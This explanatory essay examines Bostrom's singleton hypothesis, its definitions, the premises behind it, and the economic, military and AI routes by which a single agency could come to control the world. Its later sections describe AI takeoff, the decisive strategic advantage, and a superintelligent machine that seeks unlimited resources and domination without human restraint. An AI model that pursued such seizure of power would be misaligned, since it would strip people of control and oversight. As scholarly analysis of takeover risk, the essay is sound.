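# The singleton hypothesis: the argument that the world will come under a single decision-making agency

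## What a singleton is and what the hypothesis claims

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The singleton hypothesis is the prediction that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form one, ending today's plural order. A plural order, which many writers call multipolar, has several independent powers at the top and none above them. Today those powers are the world's roughly two hundred states, and no higher authority can settle their disagreements by force.

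The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced both the term and the hypothesis. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short note published in a philosophy journal in 2006, gave the definition that later writers mostly repeat. Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question but thought it more likely true than not.

Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. The agency at the top of a singleton must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It must also be able to effectively control the major features of its domain. Bostrom's examples of these features are taxation and the allocation of territory.

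Whether an agency has these powers depends partly on who else is within reach. Bostrom notes that many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. A world state could therefore stop being a singleton if a settlement on Mars declared independence, even if the state kept all its power on Earth.

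### The forms it could take

In Bostrom's account, many kinds of entity could hold the two powers, including a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine would qualify if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. A "transcending upload", a human mind transferred to a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, would qualify if it came to dominate the world. An earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), also lists a stable alliance of leading powers.

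Two further forms have no ruler. In one, every sufficiently advanced individual or culture comes to accept fundamentally the same values or goals. Those values, together with everyone who holds them, would then be an "agency" in Bostrom's broad sense. In the other, a single self-enforcing moral code spreads, under which followers give preferential treatment to one another. Once enough agents have adopted it, and provided they can monitor and punish breaches well enough, outsiders do worse than followers, so they join out of self-interest. Even if everyone adopted the code, it would produce a singleton only if it prescribed enough to coordinate the behaviour of world society as a whole and direct it at goals. A code that only forbade theft would presumably prescribe too little.

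Bostrom says that structures as different as a dictatorship and a diffuse moral code share the ability to solve global coordination problems. In these problems, each party does what is best for itself, and the result is one that all of them would have preferred to avoid. His first example is an arms race, in which each side arms because the others do, and the weapons cost a great deal even if nobody uses them. Another is a race to colonise space, which the economist Robin Hanson modelled in the 1990s and in which the competitors use up the resources they are competing for. Bostrom groups such different structures under one term because intelligent species with this ability may, in the long run, develop very differently from species without it. A singleton would not necessarily use the ability, and could leave a coordination problem unsolved or use its power for something worse.

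Bostrom compares the inside of a singleton to a liberal democratic state, which contains many independent agents with their own goals. He allows that the inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide what the singleton does. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton could limit itself to guaranteeing security and a few other minimal tasks, and the inhabitants might hardly notice it from day to day. It might even increase the diversity within its borders if that served its goals. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to assume that every singleton would have the habits of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity and micromanagement.

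According to the 2004 paper, a light structure might be enough because a singleton can step in later if some development threatens its constitution, so it need not forbid novelty and experiment in advance. But the paper also says that to be sure of its own stability, a singleton would have to regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise, perhaps through taxes or an outright ban on creating the most dangerous kinds of agent. A singleton can therefore be unintrusive about nearly everything except who might overthrow it, where the definition requires complete control.

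### Borderline cases

The United Nations is clearly not a singleton, because it has neither of the two powers that define one. Bostrom describes it and its predecessor, the League of Nations, as the two most ambitious efforts so far to set up limited forms of world government. But Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that global bodies generally cannot use force against a state that defies them and must rely on weaker inducements. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries develop civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any it judges to be building weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that wants a bomb more than it wants the help can still build one. The United Nations also depends on contributions from its members and cannot redraw a great power's borders.

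A hegemon, the strongest state in a system, is not necessarily a singleton either. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and from the political margins to a leading diplomatic and military position, but other great powers still made their own decisions. Even a much larger share of the world's wealth would not by itself make a state a singleton. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery it has trained on Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5 per cent of world output might exert real leverage over a coalition with the other 95. A hegemon becomes a singleton only when no rival can resist it or catch up with it, and economic statistics alone do not show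 when that has happened.

Treaties are a harder case. States have sometimes solved a global problem without a higher authority, as they did when they limited the use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Assadi's most detailed example of coordination without a ruler is a local one from Alanya, Turkey, where fishers in the 1970s agreed to cap the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots, spaced so that boats didn't interfere with each other. They drew lots for starting spots, and each boat moved along one spot a day. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves.

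Suppose that every state obeyed a treaty system of this kind, on arms as well as fish. Obedience alone would not make the system a singleton, because it might last only as long as each government found it convenient. If a strong member tried to leave and the others could not stop it, the world would still have many independent decision-makers, even if they were at peace. If the rules and the other members made any attempt to leave hopeless, the system would have the first power, and if its rules reached far enough, it would also have the second. It would then be a singleton, even without a capital city or a head of state. An observer could not tell these two worlds apart while no member was trying to leave.

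The test sometimes gives no clear answer. Assadi's example is the United States under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789. He starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory, so that others may use force only as far as the state permits. By that definition, Assadi cannot say whether the young United States was one state or many. If the whole world joined a similar confederation, it would be equally unclear whether to call it a world government or strong coordination among many governments.

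Under Bostrom's definition, a world government with a monopoly of legitimate force over all humanity is only one kind of singleton, so a confederation could fail Weber's test and still meet Bostrom's. The US Congress of the 1780s would not have met it, since it could not tax anyone and had to ask the states for money. But the relevant agency could be the thirteen states acting together, just as a stable alliance of leading powers counts on Bostrom's own list. Whether that union could have prevented every threat to itself, including a determined secession, is a question of degree. The definition does not specify how much of each of the two powers is enough, so two people could watch the same confederation form and disagree about whether the singleton hypothesis had come true.

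### Where the term came from, and what its breadth costs

Bostrom describes the 2005 note as a write-up of informal remarks he published in 2002, but he had used the word earlier. In a mailing-list reply on 8 September 1998 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition and whose behaviour is constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. He mentioned a long, unfinished paper on the subject. He also objected to Yudkowsky's remark about a "noncompetitive ecology", because a singleton could choose to run a fiercely competitive ecology inside itself.

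About ten weeks later, Bostrom was still unhappy with the definition. In a post of 22 November, he wrote that the concept did not imply a unity of mind and had more to do with global efficiency (Bostrom, 1998). He said Hanson's colonisation race was incompatible with the hypothesis because it would be wasteful for the world as a whole. The hypothesis did not specify the purpose of this efficiency, which might be to let humans and their successors pursue their own aims without coercion. A week later, McCluskey (1998) replied on the same list that the appropriate name for this was "noncoercive world government", and that the words probably sounded odd together because it would be difficult to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires at once.

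The complaint is fair against the November version. It only partly applies to the later definition, because Bostrom replaced efficiency, an outcome, with the ability to solve coordination problems, and added the power to suppress threats. That power is coercive even if the singleton seldom uses it. A singleton held together by converged values is a possible exception, because it would need no coercion as long as the values stayed converged.

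The definition remained very broad, and breadth has a price that is simple to state. If $A$ is the formation of a world government and $B$ the formation of some other kind of singleton, then

$$P(A \text{ or } B) \geq P(A).$$

Each form of singleton that Bostrom allows can only raise the probability of the hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis less informative. Someone who knew that a singleton would form would still not know whether people would vote in it, live under a tyrant, or exist at all. *Singleton*, an entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues on the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, notes that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might obliterate it on coming to power.

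The breadth of the definition also makes the hypothesis harder to test. Bostrom grants that wider use of cryptography may make it harder for singletons that rely on strong central control to form. A self-enforcing moral code might be less affected, so evidence against one form can leave the general claim intact. Looser wording makes this problem worse. An Effective Altruism Forum entry created by a contributor named Pablo requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent". On a generous reading of "roughly", the campaign against CFCs was already a small step towards a singleton. Bostrom justified using a single word on the grounds that all singletons share one important ability. This justification works only on the strict reading that makes the hypothesis worth arguing about, in which the ability is present in full, covers all the major coordination problems, and is secure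 against anyone who would rather not cooperate.

### Forming, lasting and being good

In September 1998, the "singleton thesis" was that "a permanent singleton will form in the non-distant future". By 2005, the hypothesis was only that a singleton would "eventually" form, with no claim that it would be permanent or that it would form in the near future.

Bostrom suggested separately, and more tentatively, that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to prevent internal challenges. Even a singleton that later broke up would make the hypothesis true. Assadi observes that a world government could last a million years before dissolving into competing states and still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that the Earth has left to support life.

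There is some tension between this and the definition. If the first power, to prevent any threat to its existence, covers every threat that will ever arise, then a singleton will almost by definition last until it chooses to stop, and it becomes very hard to say that one has formed, since nobody could check. Bostrom's "might" fits a weaker reading, on which the agency can defeat the threats that exist now and its successors may or may not be able to do the same. On this reading a singleton can form more easily, and how long it would last remains an open question.

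Bostrom says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He wants a good one because of the coordination problems it could solve, but if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Today, a state that ruins its economy may lose out to competitors, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to a more successful neighbour. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures because it would have no neighbours. The 2004 paper argues that if evolution is heading by default towards eliminating what people value, only a singleton could prevent it. Bostrom still treats what to promote now as a separate question, since a singleton might raise the risk of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent. Whether people think a singleton is desirable also matters for a forecast, because those who come to think one necessary may help to build it and those who fear it may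 resist.

The hypothesis sets no date, so no period without a singleton, however long, can refute it. It is false only if intelligent life from Earth dies out before uniting, or survives and never unites. Human extinction alone would not refute it. Bostrom's examples require a broad reading of "intelligent life" that includes machines, so a machine that had displaced humanity would count, and might itself be the singleton. Because the hypothesis requires intelligent life to survive until it unites, anyone who thinks it "more likely true than not" must also think that survival more likely than not.

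## Bostrom's case and the evidence each premise needs

Bostrom gave his reasons for expecting a singleton in a few paragraphs near the end of the 2005 note. He offered them as loose considerations and did not arrange them into a formal argument, but they amount to five premises:

1. Human organisation has grown from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's alliances and international bodies. If this growth continues, it leads to a singleton.
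2. Better surveillance, lie detection, mind control and communication, along with AI, may make a singleton easier to create.
3. A breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) could give one agency a decisive lead, which it could use to stop others from catching up.
4. If only a singleton can solve certain global coordination problems, and people become more aware of those problems, support for creating one may grow. A catastrophe could speed this up.
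5. Once formed, a singleton might be permanently stable.

Bostrom states his verdict, "more likely true than not", before giving any of these reasons. He does not assign a probability to any premise or say how much of his confidence comes from each.

### How the premises fit together

Each premise supports the hypothesis separately, and most of them could be false without undermining the others. A company with a breakthrough in AI might take over the world even if political units had stopped growing a thousand years ago. Governments might unite after a nuclear war even without lie detectors.

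A decisive lead and growing support are two ways a singleton could form. The historical trend is evidence that something favours larger units, and the new technologies might make either route easier. The hypothesis could be true even if the singleton weren't permanent, but one that fell apart after fifty years would matter much less.

A small calculation shows why it helps to have two routes. Suppose that intelligent life survives, and that each route has a 30 per cent chance of producing a singleton sooner or later. (Bostrom gives no such numbers, and these are only an illustration.) If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

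$$1 - (1 - 0.3)(1 - 0.3) = 0.51.$$

That is just enough to make the hypothesis "more likely true than not", although neither route is likely by itself. If a singleton needed both routes, the chance would be 9 per cent.

The 51 per cent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If whatever blocks one route usually blocks the other, the total falls towards 30 per cent. A one in five chance that intelligent life dies out before either route opens lowers the 51 per cent to about 41, which is too low to support the verdict.

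One route to a singleton can also push people towards the other. Bostrom lists, among the problems a singleton could solve, the danger that one state or small group will gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. He notes that this may end in a singleton too, but that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. A government that expects somebody else to gain that advantage therefore has a reason to agree to a union first.

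### The forces Bostrom names on the other side

The first force Bostrom lists against a singleton is cryptography, which he expects to matter more as more of life moves online. It mainly threatens singletons that have strong central control, but it could also threaten one based on a shared moral code by hiding breaches of the code.

The second is what Bostrom calls "enlightened resistance". If the costs and risks of creating a singleton outweigh the benefits, people may see this and oppose it. The costs could be high if one nation tried to unite the world by force while its opponents still had significant power. He adds that trying to prevent a singleton could sometimes be costly and risky too.

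This resistance, like growing support for union, assumes that people will work out whether union is worth having and then manage to act on the answer. The resisters may find it hard to act, because each would prefer that somebody else confront the would-be ruler. Neither cryptography nor resistance would do much against an agency whose lead was so large that it needed nobody's consent.

### What kind of evidence supports each premise

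Only the claim about growing political units rests mainly on the historical record. Bostrom cites *Nonzero*, a 1999 book by the journalist Robert Wright, for the trend. Testing the claim would require counting independent polities over time and measuring how large the biggest became. But even a clear trend towards fewer and larger units would not show that the number will reach one, since it could settle at five.

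Towards the end, Bostrom's list also shifts from growth in the size of the top political unit to growth in cooperation between top units. A state that absorbs a chiefdom replaces it as the highest authority, but an alliance or an international body does not replace its members, which can usually leave. Getting from this kind of cooperation to a singleton takes a further argument.

Bostrom had already given a reason for caution about such extrapolations. *The Future of Human Evolution* opens with an attack on what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep going in good directions because it has so far. The past progress he describes includes the growth of "coordinated goal-directed organization". He objects that this progress may have been luck, and that even if it was not, nothing guarantees it will continue.

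The point about luck relies on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only some histories produce people who can study them. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, every observer would still live on a planet where it had survived. This probably matters less for political history, since people in a world of small chiefdoms could also have studied their past. But the other objection, that a trend may stop, applies fully to politics. Later in the same paper, Bostrom says that if the trend towards political integration continues, its logical culmination is a singleton. This is consistent with the earlier passage only because it is conditional on the trend continuing.

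Assadi adds that for most of history the technology for a world government capable of solving global coordination problems did not exist. He uses this against people who argue that, since humanity did not choose much of its past, it will not choose its future. The same point weakens the opposite inference, that states will keep growing until there is a world state, because past trends are a poor guide if new technology changes what is possible.

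The premises about control technology, a decisive lead and permanence all rest on forecasts about technology, but the technologies don't all favour union equally. Surveillance would do more to keep a singleton in power than to create one. It helps a government control its population, but two hundred governments can all buy it, and the result might be two hundred states that are each harder to overthrow.

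Lie detection is more promising, because it could help governments trust one another. Yet Bostrom describes a way around it in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about AI far more capable than people. A leader could secretly order subordinates to cheat on a treaty, have the memory of giving the order erased, and then pass any test without lying. Bostrom also notes that digital minds could design weapons without leaving much for inspectors to find. He considers it unclear whether monitoring would become cheaper overall.

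A decisive lead depends on how fast the leader improves and how fast rivals can copy it. The key quantity is how far ahead the leader is when a lead starts to matter, and past arms races provide only indirect evidence about that.

The claim that support for a singleton will grow rests mostly on general reasoning about incentives. The more obvious the danger of an arms race becomes, the more attractive an authority that could stop it should look. Bostrom later extended this reasoning with the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate a civilisation that lacks much stronger policing and global governance. His historical evidence in 2005 was that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. These cases support the claim that catastrophes lead governments to build international institutions, but they are weaker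 evidence that those institutions will be singletons, because neither body came close to being one.

The argument also risks circularity, because creating a singleton by agreement is itself a global coordination problem, and the parties who would have to solve it are the same ones who failed to solve the others. Bostrom acknowledges in the 2014 book that large gains from cooperation do not guarantee cooperation, and gives overfishing and military spending as examples where states forgo such gains.

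### If AI stalled, or if the trend were an illusion

If AI stopped improving, the decisive lead would lose its most discussed source, although nanotechnology or an invention nobody has thought of yet could still provide one. Surveillance and communication would probably keep getting better. A singleton's permanence would seem more doubtful, since its rulers would still depend on human officials and soldiers, who can change their minds. The remaining case would mainly be for slow political union, supported by the historical trend and the incentive to escape arms races and similar problems. It would be hard to justify better than even odds of a singleton from that alone, since no international body has yet disarmed a great power against its will.

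The hypothesis sets no date, so a stall in AI progress would rule out the routes that rely on AI only if it were permanent. A pause of two centuries would just postpone them.

Suppose instead that AI keeps improving but the historical trend is an illusion, perhaps because the usual account includes the empires that grew and omits the ones that broke up. The case would lose the only premise supported by thousands of years of evidence. The premise about a decisive lead would be unaffected, because a breakthrough does not need a precedent. The incentive to unite would also remain, though there would be less reason to think that such incentives usually prevail. The hypothesis would then depend on a forecast about technology, with little support from history.

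If both supports failed, Bostrom's case would depend almost entirely on the reasoning about incentives, which gives much stronger grounds for thinking a singleton would be useful than for thinking one would form.

### How the case changed

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, which Bostrom was circulating in draft by May 2001, a singleton is mainly a remedy for where competition could lead. He imagines uploads that can copy themselves and trade mental parts. An upload hands its arithmetic to a specialist module that does it better, then does the same with language, and finally pays other modules to make its decisions. Uploads that prefer to keep these abilities are like people who grow their own vegetables, and more efficient competitors drive them out. The process might end in a rich and very advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, the workers are conscious but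 only work, because friendship, art and play no longer help anyone compete.

One country could tax this kind of outsourcing and subsidise people who refused it. But the policy would reduce its output, and rivals without the policy would outgrow it, so selection would resume among countries. A country that foresaw this might drop the policy before falling behind. Bostrom uses this reasoning to support his claim that only a singleton could control evolution.

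Assadi gives farming as a historical example of the same mechanism. It fed more people from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights over land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Nobody chose this outcome for humanity. On Assadi's account, a world government is one possible escape from such competition, but a society could also ignore its competitors and live as it liked if defence were much easier than attack.

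Even if Bostrom is right that only a singleton could prevent these outcomes, one may never form. He says there is no strong reason to assume either that evolution is heading towards them or that it isn't. The argument bears on prediction mainly by giving people one more reason to support a union.

One route in the paper doesn't require anyone to want a singleton. Human alliances shift, but Bostrom suggests that more advanced beings might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it, perhaps by scanning minds and controlling motivation. If they went to war over resources, rival coalitions would bargain for the support of those who had not taken a side. The members of the winning coalition could not turn on one another afterwards, so they would form a stable regime without competitors. Bostrom regards this as a wasteful and risky way to reach an outcome that could be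 reached by agreement. It also requires one coalition to win outright, but the war might end in stalemate or kill everyone.

The 2005 note reduced the evolutionary argument to one item in a list of coordination problems and treated the prediction as a separate subject. By 2014 Bostrom was relying much more on AI. In *Superintelligence* he examined in detail how the first project to build a superintelligent machine might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. He still mentioned the historical trend, but only briefly, and he now called it "apparent".

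He also argued that a singleton could form later even if several powers emerged from the arrival of superintelligence. A second breakthrough might put one of them far ahead, or they might unite by treaty. Another possibility builds on Carl Shulman's work on "superorganisms", groups of uploads whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Large human organisations waste much of their effort because their members have their own interests and need supervision. An organisation of wholly loyal digital minds would avoid much of that waste and could grow larger. This provides a reason, missing in 2005, why the historical trend might continue past the point where human organisations become unwieldy. However, every power that could build such minds could benefit from the same loyalty, so the result might be several very large organisations.

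Another argument in the book is weaker. Bostrom says machine intelligence would change so many of the factors affecting the size of political units that the added uncertainty may itself be a reason to take a singleton more seriously. That uncertainty should lead someone who thinks a singleton very unlikely to raise their estimate, but someone who already thinks it more likely than not should lower theirs.

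Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives little space to outcomes without a single winner. In *Superintelligence 17*, notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace commented that this probably does not reflect a broader consensus that a singleton is more likely or more important. She named Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of the opposite view.

Bostrom's 2014 arguments support the conditional claim that a power with superintelligence and a large enough lead would probably be more willing to use it to form a singleton than the United States was when it alone had nuclear weapons. He did not use them to give a new overall probability for the hypothesis. It is unclear whether his writing from 2024 to 2026 changes his estimate, so "more likely true than not" is best read as his opinion in 2005.

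## Union by force: when a technological lead becomes control of the world

Bostrom's conclusion in *Superintelligence* depends on some power having a large enough lead. States have often led the world in important technologies without coming to rule it. A case for union by force therefore has to explain why a future lead would grow large enough for its holder to defeat all its rivals combined, and why the holder would use it before they caught up.

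Most writers who expect a technological lead to become control of the world think AI would be the cause, because AI could speed up the research that produces better AI. But the argument can also be based on ordinary economic growth or a new weapon.

### How one project could pull ahead

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the question on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would at some point go from modest ability to far beyond anything else in weeks or hours, rather than years or decades, and that this would happen inside a single project. People have improved their tools for millennia with brains that have hardly changed, but an AI that could redesign itself would also improve its ability to make further improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear reactor, where adding uranium does little until each fission causes, on average, slightly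 more than one further fission, and the reaction then grows by itself.

Hanson replied that farming and industry had also made growth much faster, but that many groups had shared in each acceleration by trading with and copying one another. He thought intelligence came from too many small innovations for one project to find alone. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another set of notes for the reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that the debate depended largely on whether AI researchers had "architectural" innovations left to find, meaning single changes in design with a very large effect. Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, said he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference, and that getting a lot of details right mattered far more.

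Bostrom approached the same disagreement by comparing the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human to strongly superhuman ability, with the usual time gap between a leader and its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began, but if it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

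To estimate how far a leader might be ahead, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The slower country was about 49 months behind on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Leads used to last much longer, and China kept its monopoly on silk for over two thousand years, but knowledge now spreads faster, and spies helped the slower country in many of the later races.

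A small gap in capability between two projects can also widen during a takeoff. Bostrom's example is a takeoff that lasts a year, with one project six months ahead. For the first nine months, most of the improvement comes from people and other outside sources. Then the AI reaches what he calls the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. The rest of the takeoff takes only three months, so the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

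One of his models shows how this could happen. Outside effort alone doubles the AI's capability every 18 months. From the crossover onwards, capability $I$ follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I,$$

where $c$ is the outside effort and $I$ also measures how much the AI contributes. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18. Now suppose that a rival follows exactly the same curve six months behind. Before the crossover, a six-month lead makes the leader 26 per cent more capable. By the time the leader has reached a thousand times its crossover level, the rival has not reached four times that level, so the leader is more than 250 times as capable. The lag is still six months.

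Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration, and it makes the strong assumption that progress keeps getting easier as the AI gets smarter. If the remaining improvements got harder to find, the curve could flatten and the rival would catch up. Grace also points out that if the rest of the world produces most of the improvement before the crossover, it is presumably improving about as fast as the leader until then.

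A leader might also be harder to copy than leaders in the past. An AI project that no longer needed human staff would have no employees for competitors to hire or bribe. Bostrom also argues that a follower can fall too far behind to imitate the leader, because the leader's newest ideas work only on machinery the follower doesn't have.

If nobody wins the first race, the same reasoning applies to the later breakthrough that Bostrom calls a second transition.

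### How large the lead would have to be

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's notes, thinks that small groups normally lose such contests because even with better technology, they do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. A small group also usually gains more by selling or leasing an invention than by hiding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

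A reader replied that a project might only have to defeat the world's armies, or steal faster than others could produce, rather than match the whole economy. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than to be robbed by it. He allowed that a sudden change in which resources matter could have a similar effect. If AI research went overnight from a small part of the economy to most of its value, a company's share of the world's resources might rise from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent.

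Grace adds that an AI could be more capable than all of humanity combined without anyone gaining control of the world. If its makers sold copies to thousands of organisations, the copies would work for different owners. She suspects that circumstances will make it obvious whether to sell the AI or hoard it. She also suspects that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret in the hope of seizing power.

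### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Assadi separates two developments that could make world conquest possible. One is uneven growth, in which one country becomes much richer than all the others. The other is a shift in the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack and conquer compared with those needed to defend successfully.

The effect of uneven growth is easy to calculate. Suppose that a country produces a share $s_0$ of world output, and that its economy grows faster than the rest of the world's by $g$ a year, compounded continuously. The ratio of its output to everyone else's then grows at the rate $g$, and the time it needs to reach a share $s_1$ is

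$$t = \frac{1}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s_1/(1-s_1)}{s_0/(1-s_0)}\right).$$

To go from 15 per cent of world output to 95 per cent, a country must multiply the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's by about 108. The time this takes is the natural logarithm of 108, about 4.68, divided by the difference in annual growth rates. That is about 234 years if the country grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest, and about 23 years if it grows 20 points faster.

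In 234 years, rivals would have many chances to copy the leader or form an alliance against it. A 23-year rise could fit within one ruler's time in office. Assadi notes that the leader could also pull ahead without speeding up if its rivals stagnated. A country that kept growing at 2 per cent while the others didn't grow at all would need the same 234 years.

Assadi uses industrial Britain as his precedent and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent of world output, roughly where he puts China and the United States, to "say, 95%". The British precedent supports a lower figure. Britain's rise from 1 to 15 per cent multiplied the ratio of its output to everyone else's by about 17, and the same multiplier today would take a country from 15 per cent to about three quarters. Reaching 95 per cent would require a multiplier about six times as large.

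In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson looks for a way to get a larger increase. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI.) In recent history, growth has been roughly exponential, so countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AGI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. The growth rate itself could then rise as the economy got bigger. Davidson's simple model is

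$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is the size of the economy at the start and $k$ is a constant. If one economy starts twice as large as another, then by the time the formula sends the larger one's output to infinity, the smaller one has only doubled. Real growth would hit physical limits long before that, but the leader might already produce more than 99 per cent of world output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

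Trade complicates this picture, because countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy. Davidson puts the United States at about a quarter of world output. (Assadi's lower figure probably adjusts for differences in prices between countries.) If the rest of the world traded freely, it would be an economy three times as large and would outgrow the United States. So the leader, or a bloc of allies, needs more than half of world output to start with. Davidson thinks one country could reach that share. He estimates that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 per cent. This works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of its output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving it a share of about 73 per cent.

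But no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, the United States would have to rediscover much of what the company knows. Davidson replies that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third and still leave the leader with more than half of the world's output. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms. If economies were doubling every few weeks, the leader would soon make up the loss.

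Davidson finds copying a much more serious obstacle. If the United States had the best AI, its companies would compete to sell the AI's advice to, for example, German manufacturers, who have the factories and the workers. The AI would teach them to build better robots in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but this would make the country poorer in the short run, and Chinese companies might make the sales instead. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to make this effort, by extending their export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also attempt this.

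A bloc that succeeded would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 people out of 100 could leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and people who foresaw this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop part of it from breaking away.

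A company would have more trouble than a country. Davidson imagines one that has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else in nine months, before competitors matched its AI, it would have to double its capital every month. He originally thought this unlikely, because he expected capital to double about once a year after AGI. He later decided that AI well beyond AGI would make it more plausible.

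Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses, which limits what his argument can show about a singleton. To turn an economic lead into control of the world, the leader must either disarm poor but nuclear-armed states such as North Korea or make their weapons useless.

### When attack becomes easier

A shift in the offence-defence balance could make world conquest possible without any change in relative wealth. Assadi's example is a reliable way to block nuclear missiles. If only one nuclear power had it, that country could threaten everyone else without fearing retaliation, and might be able to conquer the world. If every country had it, nuclear weapons would no longer protect weaker countries, and whoever had the best conventional forces might win. The same invention could protect small states if it also blocked conventional attacks. The more a new technology favours defence, the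 larger the economic lead a conqueror needs.

Bostrom imagines two more extreme cases. In one, a country is so far ahead that it can disarm every other nation at the press of a button, with no deaths and almost no damage. In the other, it runs a propaganda campaign for global unity so effective that most people elsewhere want their governments to disarm. He calls the first kind of superiority "almost magical". It matters to his argument because it would remove the main reason for restraint, which is that conquering the world has always been extremely costly.

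A conqueror also needs people to govern the conquered. Bostrom quotes Shulman's suggestion that a state could copy one loyal, carefully tested upload billions of times to staff its army, police and civil service, and replace each copy with a fresh one before the old copy's loyalties drifted. This could provide one official for every other resident. The conqueror would then not need to recruit local collaborators or trust its own generals.

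### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test came between 1945 and 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage then, or been able to build one. It could have expanded its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that tried to make a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who advocated threatening or launching a first strike.

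The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, offering to give up its nuclear monopoly if an international agency under the United Nations took control of nuclear technology and of uranium and thorium mining. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their vetoes on nuclear matters, so none of them could block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and rejected the plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

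Bostrom infers that a decisive lead is not enough to gain control of the world if its holder has reasons not to use it. Governments seldom risk everything for a small chance of gaining much more, and they hesitate to take irreversible steps with unpredictable results. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 people out of 100 seize power, 35 of the 60 may then push out the other 25. A nuclear war for world control would have done almost unthinkable human and moral harm. A superintelligent machine that acted as a single agent would have no fellow conspirators to fear. It might also want unlimited resources and predict the results of an attack better. But Bostrom argues only that an AI need not share human restraint, and its designers might succeed in giving it limited goals.

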